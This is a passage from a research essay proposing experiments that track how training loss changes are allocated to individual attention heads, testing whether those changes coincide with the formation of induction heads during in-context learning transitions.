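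The evaluation set should be fixed, held-out text, with the loss computed separately for tokens that continue an earlier repetition, tokens that break one, and all other tokens. In the *Harry Potter* example from Olsson and colleagues, the prediction for the first "Mrs Potter" got worse after the transition, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. When an induction head forms, its allocation should therefore be strongly negative on tokens that continue a repetition and positive on tokens that break one. General learning would probably lower the loss on both. Repeated random sequences would give a cleaner measure of copying, and code would help reveal the later head.

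Allocations should follow the actual training updates, use Simpson's rule, and be checked against the measured change in loss at every step. The record has to begin before the previous-token heads form, while the heads that will become induction heads are still doing something else. Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps, often enough to date a transition that lasted roughly 2,000 steps. But allocating loss change along a straight line between two of those checkpoints would hide any gains and losses that cancelled within the 50 steps.

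The program should save separate totals for the query, key, value and output weights of each of the 16 heads. It should also save separate totals for the embeddings, normalisation and the output matrix, so that a burst there can count against the claim. The totals within each head would also show whether more of its loss reduction came from learning where to attend or what to copy, the two abilities that Singh and colleagues separated by clamping.

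**The null model.** Shifting the date of the transition can provide only limited evidence from one run. In 50,000 steps there are 25 separate windows of 2,000 steps, so even a perfect result would have a p-value of about 0.04. Several runs with different random seeds would give much stronger evidence. The heads of a layer are interchangeable before training, so by chance the largest burst in the second layer is equally likely to fall on any of its eight heads. Wang and colleagues trained four such models, two with two induction heads and two with one. The chance that the largest burst would fall on an induction head in all four is

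$$\left(\tfrac28\right)^2 \times \left(\tfrac18\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

The researchers would have to identify the induction heads and fix the windows before looking at the allocations.

Matching bursts would show that allocation follows the formation of a head, but not that the transition depended on that head. To test this, one could restart training just before the transition, freeze the head that is about to have the burst, and measure how much later in-context learning appears. For comparison, one could freeze each of the other seven heads in the layer in separate runs. Freezing the head would probably delay in-context learning rather than prevent it, because when Singh and colleagues trained their network with only one second-layer head at a time, every head eventually learned the task, at different speeds. In an experiment cited by Barez and colleagues, suppressing grammatical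 attention patterns in masked language models, which predict missing words, also delayed the ability that normally follows those patterns.

Transplanting weights between checkpoints of a single run would detect preparation that does not lower the loss when it occurs. The experiment would copy the later weights of a previous-token head, an induction head, or both into a checkpoint from before the previous-token heads form. In the two-parameter model, changing only $a$ or only $b$ from 0 to 1 leaves the loss at 0.5, while changing both brings it to zero. If the heads behave the same way, the previous-token head is part of the mechanism even if it has no burst when in-context learning improves.

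Changing the architecture would test whether the burst moves with the transition. To make induction possible in a single layer, Olsson and colleagues gave each head a learned number $\alpha$ that mixes the key at each position with the key before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. This change made the transition come earlier in two-layer models, so the burst should come earlier too. A one-layer model with this change has no previous-token head, so its induction head should receive the allocation that the usual design spreads over two heads.

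Linear attention could serve as a further control. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives how a single head learns to copy as the amount of training data grows. The change is abrupt with the usual softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, but continuous and then gradual with linear attention, so bursts should be narrower with softmax. This prediction is only suggestive for a single run, because the theory compares models trained on different amounts of data rather than following one model through training. Catteau and colleagues show, for their simplified model, how the two are related when every example is new.

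Nobody seems to have run the whole test, but several studies have run parts of it. Olsson and colleagues recorded how the loss on 10,000 tokens changed across the transition, then removed one head at a time and measured how closely the resulting changes in loss matched that pattern. This connects individual heads to the transition, but it measures how much the network depends on each head rather than how much that head's updates changed the loss. One puzzling exception was a head that formed in the second half of training in a six-layer attention-only model. Removing it had an effect similar to reversing the transition, although it was not an induction head. *Don't Forget!*, the study of memorised text in Pythia models, searched the three attention layers with the highest alignment scores. In the smaller models it found a single head whose removal erased most of the memorised text, but it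 did not record that head's own allocation over time.

If the bursts fall on the induction heads, and freezing those heads delays in-context learning more than freezing others does, then allocation has located the transition in the sense most readers would expect. If the bursts fall there but freezing those heads delays learning no more than freezing others, then other heads could have learned the same function about as quickly. Allocation would still correctly record where learning took place in that run, but the transition would not have depended on those particular heads.
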